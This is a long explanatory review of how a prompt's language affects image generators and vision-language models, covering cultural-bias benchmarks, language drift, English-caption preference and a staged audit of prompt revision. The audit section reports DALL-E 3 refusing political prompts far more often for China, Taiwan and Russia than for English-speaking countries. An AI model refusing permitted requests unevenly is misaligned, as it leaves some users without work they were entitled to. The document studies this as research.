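If an image's similarity to "a small Greek town" rises from 0.20 to 0.25, the relative bias is 0.05/0.20, or 25%. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, a Greek letter mainly changed the buildings in the picture, while Korean and African letters strongly changed the people. The letter ọ, which occurs in Vietnamese and several African languages, produced Vietnamese scenes in DALL-E 2 and African ones in Stable Diffusion.

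Struppek and colleagues traced the effect to CLIP, the text encoder in both generators, which placed the letters of each script close to words for the matching culture. A version of CLIP trained on about a hundred languages showed no significant association for any of the five scripts tested. They compared only embeddings, so the result doesn't show what pictures a generator with the multilingual encoder would produce. They also trained the original encoder to treat five lookalikes as ordinary letters, which removed nearly all of their effect and left picture quality about the same.

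Testers should check English prompts for stray characters. A Cyrillic "а" pasted into one looks like a Latin "a" and could spoil the baseline.

Ventura and colleagues extended this work to 200 concepts, ten languages and six generators. They also searched for strings of up to ten letters that would move pictures as close as possible to a given culture. For Chinese and Hindi, these strings worked as well as naming the nationality in English, and longer strings were not consistently better than short ones. But the search optimised a similarity measure closely related to the one later used to score the pictures, so some of this success was to be expected.

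Their comparison of text encoders helps to explain why some generators ignore the language. AltDiffusion's encoder learned to give a word and its translation similar embeddings. Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder had merely seen several languages in its training data. When the prompt contained a translated word, Stable Diffusion's pictures matched the right culture for all ten languages. AltDiffusion's matched for about half, and every wrong match was American or German. (The paper gives AltDiffusion 0.8 for translated prompts and 0.5 for prompts that name the nationality, but its argument that naming the nationality helps only makes sense if these are the other way round.)

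An encoder that represents the Turkish and English words for "building" the same way captures the request but discards most of the evidence about who wrote it. An encoder that handles Turkish poorly may keep that evidence but fail to capture that the prompt asks for a building.

### When the picture ignores the language

In *Where Culture Fades*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether prompts in other languages produce pictures from the matching cultures. Their dataset, CultureBench, has 7,932 samples from 15 language regions. Each sample is a real photograph with two captions, one naming only the object ("box made of metal") and one adding a cultural modifier ("an Italian architecture"). They translated the captions with software and checked the translations by hand. They used 70% of the samples for training, 20% for testing and 10% for examining the models.

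VLMs labelled each generated picture with one of the 15 regions or "unrecognisable". Accuracy is the share of pictures assigned to the region of the prompt's language. Random guessing among the 16 options would give 6.25%.

With the plain captions, six existing generators scored between 9.36% (Stable Diffusion XL) and 25.13% (Stable Diffusion 3.5). Adding the cultural modifier raised the scores of two multilingual generators, PEA-Diffusion from 21.65% to 35.62% and AltDiffusion from 23.05% to 44.39%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models have the cultural knowledge but that a plain prompt doesn't activate it.

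They then looked for the place where the text encoder handles culture:

1. They compared how strongly each layer linked the cultural modifier to the object. One layer stood out in each model, layer 16 in PEA-Diffusion and layer 14 in AltDiffusion.
2. They passed that layer's signals through a sparse autoencoder, a small network that splits a mixed signal into many separate features, few of which are active at once. The paper calls these features neurons.
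3. They scored each neuron by how often it was active on prompts with a modifier, multiplied by its average strength when active. A neuron active on 80% of these prompts with an average strength of 0.5 would score 0.4.
4. They kept the highest-scoring neurons for each culture and dropped those that also responded strongly to the object alone.

The table shows how accuracy changed when the researchers masked (switched off) the selected neurons, and when they tried two repairs on the plain prompts.

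| Prompt and change to the model | PEA-Diffusion | AltDiffusion |
|---|---|---|
| With modifier, no change | 35.62% | 44.39% |
| With modifier, selected neurons masked | 7.65% | 12.04% |
| With modifier, random neurons masked | 33.04% | 42.45% |
| Object only, no change | 21.65% | 23.05% |
| Object only, selected neurons amplified | 33.91% | 30.06% |
| Object only, one layer fine-tuned | 36.63% | 32.66% |

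Masking the selected neurons reduced PEA-Diffusion's accuracy almost to chance, so these neurons clearly matter. But if masking had only cancelled the modifier, accuracy should have dropped only to about 22%, the score for the object alone. Masking may also have removed the cultural content that plain prompts produce, or damaged the pictures so badly that nobody could tell which culture they showed. The masking results don't include a measure of picture quality that could settle this. The random control is also fairly weak, because most neurons in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given prompt, and switching off an inactive neuron does nothing. Masking random neurons that were equally active would have been a fairer comparison.

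A smaller demonstration gives better evidence that the model has the knowledge. The researchers kept an English prompt and the starting noise fixed, and activated the neurons for China, Japan, Italy, Germany and Ukraine in turn. The pictures visibly differed in style, although the prompt didn't mention any of these countries. The model must have stored something about each country, but the demonstration doesn't show how accurate that information was.

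Unused knowledge doesn't explain every failure. Even with a modifier in the prompt, 64% of PEA-Diffusion's pictures and 56% of AltDiffusion's were classified as the wrong region or as "unrecognisable". In these cases the model may lack the knowledge, or the object may look much the same everywhere.

### Two repairs and what they improved

The first repair needs no training. It multiplies the activity of the selected neurons by seven while the model processes the prompt, and it raised accuracy by 12.26 points for PEA-Diffusion and 7.01 for AltDiffusion. The second adds a small trainable module to the culture-sensitive layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. It raised accuracy by 14.98 and 9.61 points, respectively. Amplifying random neurons or fine-tuning at random changed accuracy by less than three points and mostly lowered it, so the gains depend on choosing the right neurons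 or layer.

On 100 captions from outside CultureBench, fine-tuning raised the number of correct pictures from 15 to 35 for PEA-Diffusion and from 15 to 32 for AltDiffusion. Amplification raised it only to 22 for PEA-Diffusion and 20 for AltDiffusion. With so few pictures, the gains from amplification could be partly due to chance.

Shi and colleagues report that their automatic judge reached 91.57% accuracy, close to the 94.18% of human experts, when both had to pick which of four real photographs matched a cultural element. This is easier than assigning a generated picture to one of 16 categories, so the result is weak evidence that the accuracies in the table are reliable. Ventura and colleagues used a more relevant baseline by running their own test of national origin on real photographs, where the VLM recognised the origin about 25% more often than in generated pictures. Anyone reusing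 CultureBench could do the same, since it contains real photographs.

A more serious concern is that the score rewards familiar ornament. A VLM can recognise a metal box from Turkey as Turkish only if the box has some familiar ornament, even though a plain one is just as Turkish. The researchers removed stereotypes from the dataset by hand, but a generator that puts the same ornament on every object would still score well. A repair that raises this score could therefore increase flattening, so a tester should check for repeated elements before and after the repair.

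Both repairs also require someone to decide in advance which culture belongs to each language. CultureBench pairs French with parts of Africa, so if a French prompt produced a picture of a Paris street, it would presumably count as wrong.

### When the language overrides the named culture

Holtermann and colleagues studied prompts that each name a culture. They combined 171 cultural identities with the words "person", "woman" and "man" in three wordings, such as "A photo of a German woman". This gave 1,539 prompts in each of 14 languages. Seven generators each produced one picture per prompt, about 150,000 in all.

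The paper calls the language of a prompt its surface and the meaning its semantics. Its Surface-over-Semantics (SoS) score compares each picture with two averages. One is the average embedding of all pictures whose prompts named the same identity, whatever the language. The other is the average embedding of all pictures whose prompts were in the same language, whatever the identity:

SoS = similarity to the identity's average − similarity to the language's average

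For example, a picture generated from a Finnish prompt for "a German person" might have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the average picture of Germans and 0.78 to the average picture from Finnish prompts. Its score is then 0.71 − 0.78 = −0.07, which is negative because the picture looks more like a typical result of a Finnish prompt than like a typical picture of a German.

The method doesn't compare pictures with captions, so it doesn't depend on how well CLIP understands Finnish. But the average picture of Germans includes pictures from the Finnish prompts, and the averages pool all seven generators. A score of zero therefore doesn't cleanly separate pictures that match the nationality named in the prompt from pictures that match the prompt's language, and comparing scores between models or languages is safer than interpreting the sign of a single score.

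Six of the seven generators had a negative average. Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest, −0.048, then Kandinsky 2.1 with −0.043, while Kandinsky 3 was almost neutral at −0.007. Only AltDiffusion had a positive average, +0.05. Its pictures followed the prompt's language mainly for Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not included in its multilingual training. This fits the text-encoder explanation, since a model is more likely to rely on the prompt's language when it can't process the words.

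Holtermann and colleagues also found a strong surface tendency in at least two languages for every generator except AltDiffusion, and in up to six for some. They call a tendency strong if the median score for a model and language is among the lowest quarter of medians across all model-language pairs. About a quarter of the pairs will always meet this definition, however good the models are, so it shows where the problem is concentrated but not how common it is.

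A VLM described each picture, and the researchers looked for words that were unusually common in the descriptions for one prompt language. Trees appeared in more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures from Finnish prompts, although the prompts asked only for people, of 171 identities. For Stable Diffusion 3, the descriptions of more than 20% of the pictures from Amharic prompts included words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush". Even AltDiffusion drew saris in more than 16% of its pictures from Hindi prompts.

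Many of these details match known stereotypes, but the paper's figures for how many match are hard to compare across languages. FLUX.1's pictures from Chinese prompts showed 61.9% of the visual stereotypes listed for Chinese people, and its pictures from Finnish prompts showed none of those listed for Finnish people. However, the Finnish list has only one entry, "sauna", while the Chinese list includes words as general as "red", "short" and "tea".

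Averages by language can also hide differences between men and women. Pictures of women followed the language significantly more than the others did for Chinese, Japanese and Hindi prompts, but less for Russian, Turkish and Finnish prompts.

### Checking the score against people

Three annotators, one each with a Chinese, German and Indian background, chose from five cultures for each of 450 pictures: the one in the prompt, one that matched the prompt's language, and three picked at random. The SoS score agreed with their majority choice for 74.0% of the pictures, compared with 78.2% for CLIPScore, which here compared each picture with one caption for each of the first two cultures. Without the English prompts, the SoS score did better, with 79.1% against 76.3% for CLIPScore. On English prompts alone, the SoS score matched the majority choice only 51% of the time, so it is poorly suited to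 measuring the English baseline.

When the SoS score indicated that a picture reflected the prompt language's culture more than the named culture, people agreed in 94.8% of cases. This precision can't cover every picture, because a method that always chooses one of two answers can't have an overall accuracy below both of its precision figures. The precision figures probably leave out pictures for which people chose one of the random cultures. If so, people saw neither the named culture nor the language's culture in about one in six pictures generated from non-English prompts, and those pictures need a separate category.

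Scores for the three wordings of each prompt correlated at about 0.9 but differed by about 0.025 on average, which is half the distance between AltDiffusion's average score and zero. A small negative score for one identity in one language may therefore come from the wording. The overall pattern is more reliable, and it wasn't limited to people. When the researchers repeated the test with houses in seven languages, the scores correlated at 0.876 with those for people.

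### What a prompt's language should imply

The two studies judge the same behaviour differently. The table shows how each would treat a generator's response to a Turkish prompt.

| What the generator draws | No culture named (CultureBench) | "A Japanese person" (SoS) |
|---|---|---|
| The same as for the English prompt | Failure | Success |
| Something Turkish | Success | Failure |

The two tests don't conflict if a generator uses the prompt's language only when the prompt leaves the culture open. But a tester who runs only one of them can reward the wrong model. Stable Diffusion 3.5 had the highest CultureBench score of the six unrepaired generators, but its predecessor, Stable Diffusion 3, tended strongly overall to follow the language in the SoS test. Version 3.5 also did poorly on an automatic measure of how well people would think a picture fits its prompt (−1.01, against −0.11 for AltDiffusion).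 It may have earned some of its CultureBench points by reacting to the language without following the request. AltDiffusion came second on CultureBench and first on the SoS test, so a model can do well on both.

Open prompts, which don't name a culture, are the disputed case. Shi and colleagues think that a Turkish prompt for "a traditional building" should produce a Turkish building. The prompt asks for some tradition, so any picture has to show a particular one, and the picture that English speakers get is no more neutral than an Ottoman house. Language is also evidence about the user. Most people who write in Turkish live in Turkey, and an illustrator there would probably draw something local without asking. If a generator ignores this, Turkish users have to name their own country in every prompt, which Americans rarely need to do.

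However, the language of a prompt doesn't reliably show which place the user wants to see. People write Turkish in Cyprus, Bulgaria and Germany, and a Kurdish user in Turkey may write Turkish without wanting a Turkish building. Guessing the place is much less reliable for Arabic, Spanish, French and English, because each is spoken in many countries. Someone translating a textbook on world architecture would reasonably expect the pictures to stay the same. The results for Finnish and Hindi also suggest that when generators respond to the prompt's language, they often add stereotypes such as snow and saris.

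The prompt's language is better treated as a reason to change the mix of pictures than as an instruction about what every picture should show. Given 100 prompts in Turkish for a building, a generator could draw many Turkish buildings and some from elsewhere. Drawing only Turkish buildings would replace one default with another. Adapting to the language is easier to justify for a traditional building or a breakfast than for "a person", where the generator would be guessing someone's ethnicity from their language. Holtermann and colleagues also think the right score depends on the prompt, and suggest that the language may reasonably influence "house of the president" but should not affect "a medieval knight". Whatever standard the tester chooses, a culture named in the prompt should take priority over the language, and the report should give the share of pictures from each culture so that readers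 with a different standard can judge the result.

### Whether the effect persists in current systems

The generators in both studies are older open models, and the 2026 measurements on newer systems only partly answer the question. In the test by Lyu and colleagues, language had only a small effect on values, which suggests that current systems still largely ignore the language of an open prompt. In one of their examples, six systems drew a family setting the rules for their home, and the English and Chinese versions were very similar in composition and content. Naming China also had nearly the same effect in both languages, so there is no sign that the language overrides a named country. But neither result covers visible cultural elements.

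Urman and colleagues did look at visible elements, in a small study of Switzerland. They gave the same 280 prompts to FLUX.2-dev, a recent open model, and the older Stable Diffusion XL, in German, French or Italian and in English with "in Switzerland" added. The words that distinguished the pictures by language were generic, such as "billboard" and "stovetop", and not recognisably cultural. This suggests that the language effect is weak for major European languages. The study can't show whether a language overrides a named culture, because German, French and Italian are all official languages of Switzerland. The researchers also didn't remove pictures that failed to show what the prompt asked for.

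*Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026) provides indirect evidence about whether image generators understand Chinese prompts. It ranked 18 generators on Chinese prompts and again on 1,000 English ones, and the order hardly changed. GPT Image 2 led in both languages, while GPT Image 1.5 and Nano Banana 2.0 swapped second and third place. None of the leading systems seems to have a particular weakness in Chinese, which makes it less likely that they react to the script without understanding the words. But the test measures picture quality, not culture, and the ranking could also have stayed stable if every model's scores dropped equally.

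None of these studies repeats the SoS test on a current commercial system using prompts whose language conflicts with the culture they name, such as an Amharic prompt for a Japanese person. The older models failed most clearly in languages with little training data, so a new test should include several such languages. Testers should also save any revised prompt the system returns, because Imagen 4 and DALL-E 3 returned all of theirs in English, and their image models may never have processed the user's language.

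## Testing whether a model answers in the language it was asked in

The language of a prompt can change what an image generator draws. A related problem in VLMs is language drift, a shift towards a dominant language, usually English, when the user addressed the model in another one. For example, a VLM asked in Thai about a picture may answer in English, which is useless to someone who reads only Thai, even if the answer is correct.

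The basic test is to ask a model the same questions in many languages, with and without a picture, and compare how often it answers in the language of the question. Suppose a model answers 100 Thai questions in Thai 90 times without pictures and 60 times with them. Adding the pictures lowered the rate by 30 percentage points. Someone who tested only with pictures would attribute all 40 failures to them, even though the model also fails to answer in Thai 10 times without them.

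Many questions make no sense without the picture, so the text-only version usually replaces the picture with a written description. A description in Thai also gives the model more Thai text to follow, and part of the 30-point drop could come from losing that text. A tester can rule this out by including the description in both versions and adding the picture to only one.

### Identifying the language of an answer

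Programs such as GlotLID can identify the language of thousands of answers, but they make more mistakes on short ones. The answer "pizza" could be Italian, English or German, so testers should ask the model for a full sentence. In *Why do LLaVA Vision-Language Models Reply to Images in English?* (2024), Hinck, Holtermann and colleagues also labelled 1,000 answers by hand and used them to correct for the program's errors.

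Languages with little text online need more checking. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data* (2026), Gemini and GPT-4o Mini wrote texts in Fongbe, a language of Benin. GlotLID, a language-identification program, classified only 63% of Gemini's texts and 53% of GPT-4o Mini's as Fongbe, and most often labelled the others English, Yoruba or French. Some of the texts may have mixed in English or French, but the program may also have misclassified correct Fongbe, and only a Fongbe speaker could tell which.

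Giving each answer a single language label also misses answers that switch language only in places. *Cross-lingual Collapse* (2025), a study of text models, describes answers that are in the right language but keep English for technical terms and for headings such as "Step 1".

### What pictures did to early open models

Hinck and colleagues began this line of work with LLaVA-type models, a family of open VLMs. They gave four of these models 7,740 tasks in 14 languages, drawn from three existing test sets. They ran each task twice, once with the picture and once with a description of it.

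Adding the picture lowered the share of answers in the right language by 6 to 14 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, depending on the test set. The drop was 11 to 19 points for the 13-billion version and 43 to 53 points for the much smaller LLaVA-Gemma. The drop for the fourth model, BakLLaVA, was not significant on one test set. About 11% of the tasks were in English, where answering in English is correct, so the drop for the other languages was probably somewhat larger.

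### Tracing the drift to the language model

The English bias could have come from any part of LLaVA-1.5. Its language model, Vicuna, was trained mainly on English text, and its image encoder, CLIP, was trained on English captions. More than 99% of the examples used to train the combined model were in English. Hinck and colleagues trained 14 versions with different combinations of language model, encoder and training language. The table shows how each change affected the share of answers in the right language when the question came with an image.

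| Change | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with more training in Chinese or German | +17 points | +7 points |
| Picture encoder trained without text (DINOv2) | −20 points | −11 points |
| Training examples machine-translated into Chinese or German | −16 points | −37 points |

Only changing the language model reduced the drift. Replacing CLIP made it worse, so CLIP's English captions are unlikely to be the main cause. But this doesn't fully rule out the picture encoder, because the new encoder may have worked badly with the rest of the system. Poor translations may explain why the Chinese and German training examples didn't help.

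The 17-point gain may overstate how much the new language model changed the effect of pictures. The paper's statistical analysis assumes that every version answers in the right language equally often when there is no picture. If the Chinese-English model answers in Chinese more often even without pictures, the analysis would count that advantage as a smaller picture effect.

The researchers also looked inside the models. The embeddings of pictures formed a group of their own, apart from text in any language, so there was no sign that the connecting layer had placed pictures close to English words. They then tried to steer the language model as it wrote:

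1. They gave it the sentence "Describe this image in detail." in English and in the target language.
2. At a layer a third of the way through the model, they subtracted the internal numbers for the English sentence from those for the translation.
3. They added this difference at the same layer for every word the model generated.

Steering reduced the average drop from 17.5 to 10.3 points for the larger LLaVA-1.5 and from 68.1 to 51.3 for LLaVA-Gemma. This shows that a change inside the language model can reduce drift, but not that the drift started there, since a push towards Chinese should produce more Chinese answers whatever the cause. In BakLLaVA, steering raised the rate to 9.8 points above the level without pictures, so it did more than undo the effect of the picture. There is better evidence that the drift starts in the language model, because replacing that model was the only change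 that helped.

### A repair using text in several languages

Training a language model on English picture examples may make it less likely to answer in other languages. Pikabea, Lacunza and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers in Visual Language Models via Multilingual Textual Regularization*, tried to prevent this by mixing in text-only examples. They built a VLM from Salamandra, a language model trained on 35 European languages. They trained one version only on English picture data, and another on the same data plus text-only examples in 21 languages, about one for every 20 picture examples. They then blended the second version's weights with those of the original language model.

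| Measure | English picture data only | With added text | Added text, then merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German captions in German | 2.7% | 88.7% | 94.1% |
| Spanish captions in Spanish | 4.4% | 92.9% | 96.4% |
| French captions in French | 12.2% | 85.7% | 95.5% |
| Dutch captions in Dutch | 5.6% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Russian captions in Russian | 3.8% | 52.9% | 92.4% |
| Average of four English picture benchmarks | 53.1 | 53.0 | 46.4 |

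The added text caused almost no loss of accuracy on average, though accuracy fell by 2.7 points on a benchmark of real-world photographs and rose by 1.4 on one of diagrams. Merging lowered the diagram score by nearly 17 points compared with the first version.

The repair works only for languages in the added text. When Pikabea and colleagues left German out of this text, the model captioned pictures in German 5.4% of the time. The best amount of text is unclear. Captions were in Russian 91.5% of the time with a quarter of the standard amount, 52.9% with the standard amount, and 93.3% with double. Chance differences between training runs may explain this variation.

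GlotLID also accepted some captions that contained English words. A stricter check by a second language model gave rates about 10 points lower for most languages and about 20 points lower for German and Russian. This check wrongly rejected some correct captions, so the true rates probably lie between the two. The study had no text-only comparison, so it can't show whether the first version had stopped answering in German altogether or only when it was given a picture.

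### Why a model slips into another language

Research on text models suggests that a model can switch to the wrong language even when a suitable word in the right one is among its top choices. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing from a list ranked by probability. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined points where a token from the wrong language was among the likely choices. In the open model Qwen3-8B, a wrong-language token ranked first at 56.74% of these points, but a token in the right language was in the top three at 99.29% of them. A small adjustment may therefore be enough to correct the model.

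Part of the problem is the length of the tokens' embeddings. A token's score is the cosine similarity between its embedding and the model's internal state, multiplied by the lengths of both. Suppose a Hebrew token has a cosine of 0.55 and a length of 1.0, and a Chinese token has a cosine of 0.50 and a length of 1.2. The internal state's length is the same for both, so it can be left out. The Chinese token then scores 0.60 and the Hebrew token 0.55, even though the Hebrew token matches the internal state better.

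In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens had embeddings among the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from low-resource languages. Zhang and colleagues note that this difference can't explain confusion between English and Chinese, since both have long embeddings. Their figures also concern switches partway through a text, whereas a VLM that answers entirely in English uses the wrong language from the first word. The same mechanism could cause that error, but they didn't test it.

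### What is known about current commercial models

No 2026 study appears to have repeated the comparison with and without pictures on current commercial models. The 2024 rates come from open models with at most 13 billion parameters, so they aren't reliable estimates for today's systems. Two recent studies each cover part of the question.

*Lost in the Tower of Babel* (Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested text-only answers from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two open models, using short tasks in 203 languages and long writing tasks in 141. In the long tasks, all five models stayed almost perfectly in the requested language when it was among the best documented, but they were much less reliable in languages with the least data. When they failed, they rarely refused and usually gave a faulty answer. A new test with pictures might therefore find almost no language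 drift if it covered only languages such as German and Spanish.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MInfoVisQA*, used pictures but measured accuracy rather than the language of the answers. They translated the labels in charts and tables into 24 languages and asked 25 models questions about the images. With English questions, all 25 were less accurate when the labels were in other languages. GPT-6 Astra fell from 86.7% to 82.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 82.8% to 81.3%. Some of this loss may come from translation errors, since both human reviewers were native Chinese speakers who relied on translation tools for most of the languages. The scoring accepts any answer with the right meaning, so an answer in the wrong language could count as correct.

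### When a model favours English captions

A model can favour English even when it doesn't write in English. Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026), in *MultiInpaintCOCO*, tested this with 953 pairs of pictures that differ in one detail, such as whether a man is feeding a giraffe or an elephant. They showed twelve models a picture with two captions, a correct one in one language and a wrong one in another.

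The score compares errors in both directions. Suppose that, over 1,000 examples, a model wrongly chooses the English caption over a correct Czech one 200 times, and the Czech caption over a correct English one 70 times. The score is (200 − 70) / 1,000 = 0.13 in favour of English. A model that made errors at random would score about zero.

Averaged over all models and the 13 other languages, the score was 0.09 in favour of English. It was highest against Azerbaijani (0.24) and lowest against languages including Arabic and Hindi (0.05). These scores mean that errors lean towards English, not that models usually choose the English caption. Google's Gemma 3 had the strongest preference for English, while Qwen 3 had almost none.

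Poor understanding of the other languages doesn't explain Gemma's preference. When both captions were in the same language, it scored 56.9% in English and slightly higher in Arabic, Greek and Ukrainian, yet it disfavoured captions in all three when the alternative was in English. French instructions produced a similar pattern, so the bias doesn't seem to depend on the instructions being in English. The models made few mistakes when the two captions described unrelated scenes. The preference for English therefore seems strongest when the choice is hard, as between "small" and "tiny".

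### When the context and question are in different languages

*Vision-Language Models are Fragile Multilingual Associators* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty et al., 2026) tests whether a model can combine facts given in two languages. Its test, M²BIND, shows the model a picture of two coloured shapes, such as a cyan cube and a yellow cone. The accompanying text assigns a letter to each colour, for example by stating that the yellow object contains item I. The question asks which item the cone contains. To answer, the model has to find the cone's colour in the picture and connect it with the letter in the text.

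The answer is always a letter, so it doesn't show which language the model is answering in. The researchers measured accuracy and a margin, which is the average difference between the log probabilities the model gives the right letter and the wrong one. With natural logarithms, a margin of 5.45 means the right letter is typically about 230 times as likely as the wrong one, and a margin of 2.80 means about 16 times.

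| Context and question | LLaVA accuracy | LLaVA margin | Qwen2.5-VL margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and English | 99.5% | 5.45 | 5.85 |
| English and Arabic | 94.0% | 3.40 | 6.67 |
| Mandarin and Arabic | 90.0% | 2.80 | 4.85 |
| Arabic and Mandarin | 90.5% | 2.85 | 3.76 |

In a newer LLaVA model, the link between object and letter weakened when the languages were distant, even though accuracy stayed at 90% or above. With closely related languages, such as English and Dutch, the margin stayed at 5 or higher. Distance between languages can't explain the results for Qwen2.5-VL, whose margin was higher for English with Arabic than for English alone, and lowest (3.71) when both parts were in Mandarin.

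Some of LLaVA's losses occurred because about 12% of the Arabic prompts and 5% of the Mandarin ones exceeded its length limit, which cut off part of the text. The paper gives two figures, 0.90 and 2.55, for how far the margin falls when everything is in Arabic, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Even so, recording the probabilities is worthwhile because accuracy alone would have made the links look much more stable.

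### When the language and the cultural content fail separately

Suppose a user shows two VLMs a picture of canjeero, a Somali flatbread, and asks in Somali what it is. One identifies it correctly but replies in English. The other replies in fluent Somali but calls it Ethiopian injera. Only the first would pass a test of content, and only the second would pass a test of language. *LinguaMap* (2026), a study of text models, therefore scores accuracy and language separately.

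In *Not Truly Multilingual*, Singh, Pawar and colleagues (2026) found that models often gave wrong answers in the right script. They asked ten VLMs multiple-choice questions in Punjabi about pictures of festivals, landmarks and other subjects. Each question appeared in Gurmukhi, the script used in India, in Shahmukhi, used in Pakistan, and in Latin letters. The models had to return the exact text of an option. Of the errors, 99.59% were wrong options and the rest were empty answers. GPT-4o was right 90.93% of the time in Gurmukhi but answered only 78.13% of the questions correctly in all three scripts. Copying an option makes it easy to use the right script, so these figures don't show how often the models would switch to another language or script when writing their own answers.

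*Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (Marwah, Garimella and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite failure in a text-only test. When an irrelevant Hindi sentence was placed before English trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B wrote 58% of its answers in Devanagari, the Hindi script. Of these Devanagari answers, 148 were to questions the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of the 148 were still correct, such as "Colombia" written in Devanagari. Scoring by exact wording counted those 120 as errors and raised the apparent error rate from 47% to 71%.

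An answer can also be correct and in the right language but follow English conventions, as *Cross-Lingual Response Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) points out in a study of Claude in six languages. For instance, a Romanian user who asks what to bring to a dinner could get advice in good Romanian that describes American manners.

Reports should give the share of answers that are right in both language and content, because it can't be calculated from the separate rates. If 80% of answers are in the right language and 70% have the right content, anywhere from 50% to 70% could be right in both. CVQA, the test by Romero and colleagues, would be a good starting point, since it has every question in English and in the local language. Testers would need to remove the answer options so that the model has to generate its own answer.

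## Finding which stage of an image system introduces the error

Tests of image generators usually judge the finished picture, which doesn't show a developer what to repair. Suppose a system keeps adding pyramids when users ask for a jogger in Egypt. If the image model learned this in training, the developer can change the training pictures. If a language model added the pyramids while revising the prompt, the developer would have to change how the system revises prompts. New training pictures won't help in that case, because an image model that follows its prompt will still draw pyramids.

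### Separating the stages

A tester can separate prompt revision from image generation in four steps:

1. Send the prompt to the commercial system and save the revised prompt along with the picture.
2. Look in the revised prompt for places, clothes and objects that the user didn't ask for.
3. Give both the original and the revised prompt to an image model that doesn't revise prompts, using the same settings and the same starting noise.
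4. Count how often each unrequested element appears in the two sets of pictures.

The second step can show that revision added the pyramids, but the image model might have drawn them anyway. The last two steps test this. The table shows some possible results for 100 prompts about ordinary jobs in Egypt.

| Pyramids with the original prompts | Pyramids with the revised prompts | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
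| 3 | 60 | Prompt revision |
| 58 | 60 | The image model |
| 30 | 60 | Both |
| 60 | 20 | The image model, with revision removing some of its clichés |

A revised prompt is also longer than the original, and the added detail changes the picture in ways unrelated to culture. In one example from Urman and colleagues, Google's Imagen 4 expanded "a couple" into a man and a woman embracing on a beach at sunset. The tester should therefore also put prompts that name no country through the same revision and generate pictures from the results. If sunsets are equally common with and without Egypt in the prompt, they come from the revision in general rather than from the mention of Egypt.

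### How the WORLDVIEW audit worked

Urman and colleagues used this approach to audit OpenAI's DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026. Their benchmark, WORLDVIEW, uses 280 short descriptions of everyday situations, such as "a family" or "a person doing sports". Each description appears once in English with no country named and once for each of 31 pairings of a language with a place, such as Finnish with Finland or French with Cameroon. The prompts for a pairing are written in its language and name its place. This gives 280 × 32 = 8,960 prompts.

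The revisions often added national symbols to unrelated subjects. DALL-E 3 placed an Australian opposition politician in front of the Sydney Opera House, with a koala in the foreground. GPT-Image-1.5 put a Finnish lawyer on a street of snow-dusted buildings with a hint of the Finnish flag. Revision can also make a default more diverse. When the prompt was "a family", with no country named, DALL-E 3 changed it to an East Asian mother and a Caucasian father with Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children.

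DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 returned every revised prompt in English, so any effect of the user's language probably came through the revision. The image model would then not receive the Finnish or Arabic prompt, so a repair inside that model, such as amplifying the neurons linked to cultural content, could not act on it. For GPT-Image-1.5, the share of revised prompts in a language other than English ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the pairing and the topic. The researchers machine-translated these prompts into English before scoring them.

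Testers can choose which language model revises prompts for GPT-Image-1.5. Urman and colleagues chose GPT-5.4 nano, partly to save money, so their results may not apply to a larger model. They also analysed only one revision per prompt, although the system may revise the same prompt differently another time.

The audit also found errors at an earlier stage, the safety filter. DALL-E 3's refusals were almost all for political prompts. It refused 72% of the political prompts for mainland China, 66% of those for Taiwan and 50% of those for Russia, compared with less than 17% for the English-speaking countries. A tester who reports only one refusal rate for the whole benchmark would miss this pattern, because DALL-E 3 produced a usable result for 8,808 of the 8,960 prompts, which suggests an overall refusal rate of only 1.7%.

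### Markedness

The audit's markedness score measures how much naming a place changes the revised prompt. It is the cosine distance between the embedding of the revision that names a place and the embedding of the revision of the same prompt without one:

markedness = 1 − cos(revision with a place, revision without a place)

If the revisions of "a lawyer in Finland" and "a lawyer" have a cosine similarity of 0.53, the markedness is 0.47.

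The United States had the lowest score in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31, followed by the United Kingdom with 0.24 to 0.35. Finland with Finnish prompts had the highest, up to 0.47 in DALL-E 3, and Middle Eastern and North African countries were close behind. A high score isn't a fault in itself, because a prompt that names Finland should produce something different from one that names no country. The low score for the United States suggests that the revisions without a country were already fairly American.

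The three systems ranked the pairings in a similar order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.57 and 0.67. At 0.6, two systems agree on which of two pairings ranks higher about 80% of the time. Revision length doesn't explain the markedness scores, since the correlation between them was only −0.031.

Translation and country names may also have raised some scores. The prompts for the United States and the United Kingdom were in English, like the baseline, while most others went through translation, which can change the wording. Language can't be the whole explanation, because Germany, with German prompts, had the next lowest score. Urman and colleagues describe removing place names before they counted words, but not before they computed embeddings. Anyone repeating the audit should remove the names before both steps and revise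 each baseline prompt twice. The distance between those two revisions would show how much of a score of 0.21 is ordinary variation.

### Flattening

Markedness doesn't show whether a system uses the same few ideas for every subject. For that, the researchers looked for distinctive words, meaning words that are common in the revisions for one pairing and rare in the others. They then combined two shares:

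- Prevalence is how much of the vocabulary for a pairing is distinctive.
- Spread is how many of the prompts contain the ten most distinctive words.

The flattening score is the mean of the share of the vocabulary that is distinctive and the share of prompts that the top ten words reach. If these shares are 18% and 92%, the score is (0.18 + 0.92) / 2 = 0.55.

A spread of 92% probably means that at least one of the ten words appears in 92% of the prompts, not that every word does. Ten words that each appeared independently in 22% of the prompts would together reach about 92%. So some cliché is nearly always present, but "snow" alone may be much less common.

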